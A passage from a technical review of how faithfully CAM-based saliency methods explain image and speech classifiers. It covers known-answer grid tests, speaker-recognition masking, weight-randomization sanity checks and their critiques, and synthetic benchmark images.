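The strip covers 24% of the image, but a uniform map would score 49% (the square root of 0.24) because the ratio is not a share of the brightness. All the methods with one weight per channel therefore score lower than a uniform map would, but clearly above the correct value of zero.

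Replacing Grad-CAM's weights with those of Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM reduced the error by at most about three percentage points. The standard deviation across images was about 10 points for these two methods and 12 to 13 for Grad-CAM, so a gap of that size could be due to chance. Grad-CAM++ was worse than Grad-CAM by about six points on the joined photographs and seven on the generated images, which is less likely to be due to chance. Its maps tend to be brighter overall, which probably brightens the strip too.

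HiResCAM scored zero because the gradient is zero in all the rows that the dense layer ignores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LayerCAM, which they mention as future work. LayerCAM would also score zero at the same layer, since it multiplies each activation by the same gradient after removing negative values.

The HiResCAM map is still inaccurate, despite its score of zero. It is blank over the lower 61% of the image, but only the lowest 24% has no influence on the class score. The remaining 37% can affect it through the filters' overlap. LayerCAM would miss the same region at the last layer. Its maps from earlier layers could show some of it, because the gradient at those layers is non-zero wherever an activation can still reach the visible rows.

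### Finding one voice among several

People can't judge a heatmap of a voice by eye, so Li and colleagues joined speech recordings together to test whether Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM could find a particular speaker. They used a 34-layer ResNet trained to recognize 5,994 speakers from spectrograms, which show the strength of each sound frequency over time.

On recordings of a single speaker, the three methods did about equally well on insertion and deletion. The researchers then joined passages by a target speaker, A, with passages by other speakers, B and C. They multiplied each spectrogram by its heatmap and measured how often the network identified A. If a map highlights A and darkens the others, the network should identify A more often than it does from the unmasked recording. The table shows the percentage of correct identifications with maps averaged over all four stages of the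 network.

| Order of speakers | No mask | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 49.2 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 71.6 |
| A, B, A | 83.6 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 92.2 |
| B, A, B | 15.4 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 44.6 |
| A, B, C | 30.3 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 58.9 |

LayerCAM improved recognition in all four arrangements, while the other two methods hardly changed it. Li and colleagues conclude that LayerCAM is the only reliable method of the three for speaker recognition. However, its map from the first stage reduced accuracy to between 4% and 9% in every arrangement, and with the order A, B, A, its maps from the third and fourth stages were also slightly worse than no mask. These results contradict their claim that LayerCAM's maps help at every layer.

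The rescaling of the maps may explain why Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM made so little difference. It uses a tanh function that raises a value one-fifth of the peak to 0.76, so applying a map that covers all the speech fairly evenly leaves the recording almost unchanged. The results near the baseline therefore show that these maps failed to separate the speakers, but not that they highlighted the wrong speaker.

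This test resembles GridPG more than DiFull because the other voices can affect the score. The researchers know which passages contain the target speaker's voice, but not how much the network relies on each one.

The finding probably carries over to images only in part. Two voices are likely to activate many of the same channels, as two dogs do, and one weight per channel cannot separate them. A dog and a truck share fewer channels, so the other methods should have less trouble with them. The speech network's final pooling also keeps frequency bands separate and feeds several dense layers, so the gradients can vary by location. In an image ResNet with global average pooling, the last layer's gradients are the same at every location, so LayerCAM has no such advantage there. Its advantage in earlier layers is more likely to carry over, since LayerCAM also did better there in the masking tests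 on VGG-16.

### Scrambling the network's weights

Another test changes the whole network instead of cutting off a region. It replaces the learned weights with random ones, which should change the heatmap if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this parameter randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* after noticing that some methods produce maps that look much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning.

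In the main version of the test, they randomized the layers one after another, from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact. In a related test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize its training images, and checked whether its maps differed from those of a normally trained network.

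Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passes and that Guided Backpropagation fails, because Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. But on SSIM, one of their own measures of how similar two images look, Grad-CAM's maps before and after randomization were about as similar as those of the methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, which may raise the SSIM score between any two of them.

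Wang and colleagues repeated the test in the Score-CAM paper and reported that Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM all pass. Their evidence is a set of example heatmaps that change as more layers are randomized, but they did not measure how similar the heatmaps were. They did not include Ablation-CAM, and LayerCAM did not yet exist.

Even with good measurements, passing would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because the test only requires the map to change, and a wrong map can change too. A program that used the network's weights to choose a random spot would pass. Grad-CAM passes and still highlights parts of the image that cannot affect a network's output.

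Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the test can even reward noise. SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. That is a nearly perfect result on the randomization test for a method that explains nothing. Methods with noisy gradients get some of the same benefit.

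They also found that the randomization test and masking tests rank methods differently. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did poorly under randomization but clearly outperformed three gradient methods when the researchers covered regions of the image and measured the effect on the network's output.

Their other objection is that a faithful map should stay partly the same when weights are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to a smooth patch of lake, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are learned or random, so the patch should stay dark. In ResNets, skip connections carry activations past the randomized layer, so the output may change little. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, and the explanation looked largely the same, as a faithful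 explanation should.

In CAM methods, randomizing only the layers after the chosen feature maps changes the weights of those maps but not the maps themselves. A place where no channel is active therefore stays dark in the heatmap before and after randomization. Score-CAM's weights also stay positive, so its new heatmap is another positive mixture of the same feature maps. Some similarity between the two heatmaps is unavoidable, and a larger change would not mean a better method.

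The result can depend on the task as well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with several objects in each image, where the label depends on only one of them. For example, one network learned to name a shape and another to name a digit in the same pictures. In these tests, Guided Backpropagation also passed the randomization test, as its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. The paper concludes that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation.

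Researchers still use the randomization test. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a small network for recognizing crop diseases, reports that randomizing the classifier and the last stage made Grad-CAM's maps nearly uniform. This shows that the original maps depended on the learned weights, but not that they marked the right part of the leaf. The study also compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ in a masking test on 200 images, where the average loss of confidence was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++.

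### Synthetic images

A tester can also design images in which only one object is informative, instead of changing the network. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They varied the colour, size, angle and position of the shapes and took the backgrounds for all six classes from the same collection, so that they gave no clue to the class. The training and test images had different backgrounds. The networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly, which they could do only by using the shapes.

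The reference map for each image marks the shape's pixels, and many of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for coarse heatmaps. Domeniconi and colleagues ran Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM at the shallowest stage of four networks and measured how closely each map matched the reference. They used the results to judge evaluation measures and published only how well each measure agreed with the reference, so the experiment doesn't show which of the three methods was most accurate. It also left out Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM.

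Another test uses FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds built from separate parts. Removing a part, such as the beak, shows how much the network's output depends on it, and the tester can compare that change with the importance the heatmap gives the part. This comes closer to a known answer than an outline of the object does, because it measures how much each part matters to that network.

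Such removals help to show which parts of the shape the network uses, which an outline of the shape cannot show. The design guarantees that the background is uninformative, but not that the network uses the whole shape. If a network recognized a triangle by one corner, a faithful map would highlight that corner and lose points for missing the rest. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes, and plan to add more kinds of objects and objects that partly hide one another.

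The grid experiments by Rao and colleagues still seem to be the only known-answer tests that cover Grad-CAM and all four successors together.

### From artificial settings to ordinary images

The error that DiFull exposes can't occur at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet. Global average pooling treats all locations in a channel equally, so a single weight describes the channel exactly, and if a photograph contains two dogs, both contribute to the score. Rao and colleagues produced the error in ResNets by giving each photograph its own classifier. In VGG-16, the dense layers can treat locations differently without this change, so the error can occur on ordinary images. The tests don't show how large it is there, because they use regions with no influence on the score, while most regions in an ordinary VGG-16 probably have some.

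The test images are also unusual. The grids join photographs at sharp borders and use only photographs that the network classified with near certainty. The joined and generated animal images put a second object of the same class in the part of the image that the network cannot use, which is the hardest case for a method with one weight per channel. If that part showed grass or sky, fewer of the relevant channels would be active there and the error would probably be smaller.

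Most importantly, no region of an ordinary photograph is known in advance to be irrelevant. In a photograph of a boat, the network may use the hull, the water or both, in proportions that nobody has measured. LayerCAM scored nearly perfectly in DiFull, so it would leave the water dark if the network had no connection to the water. The score doesn't show whether LayerCAM divides the brightness correctly between the hull and the water when the network can use both.
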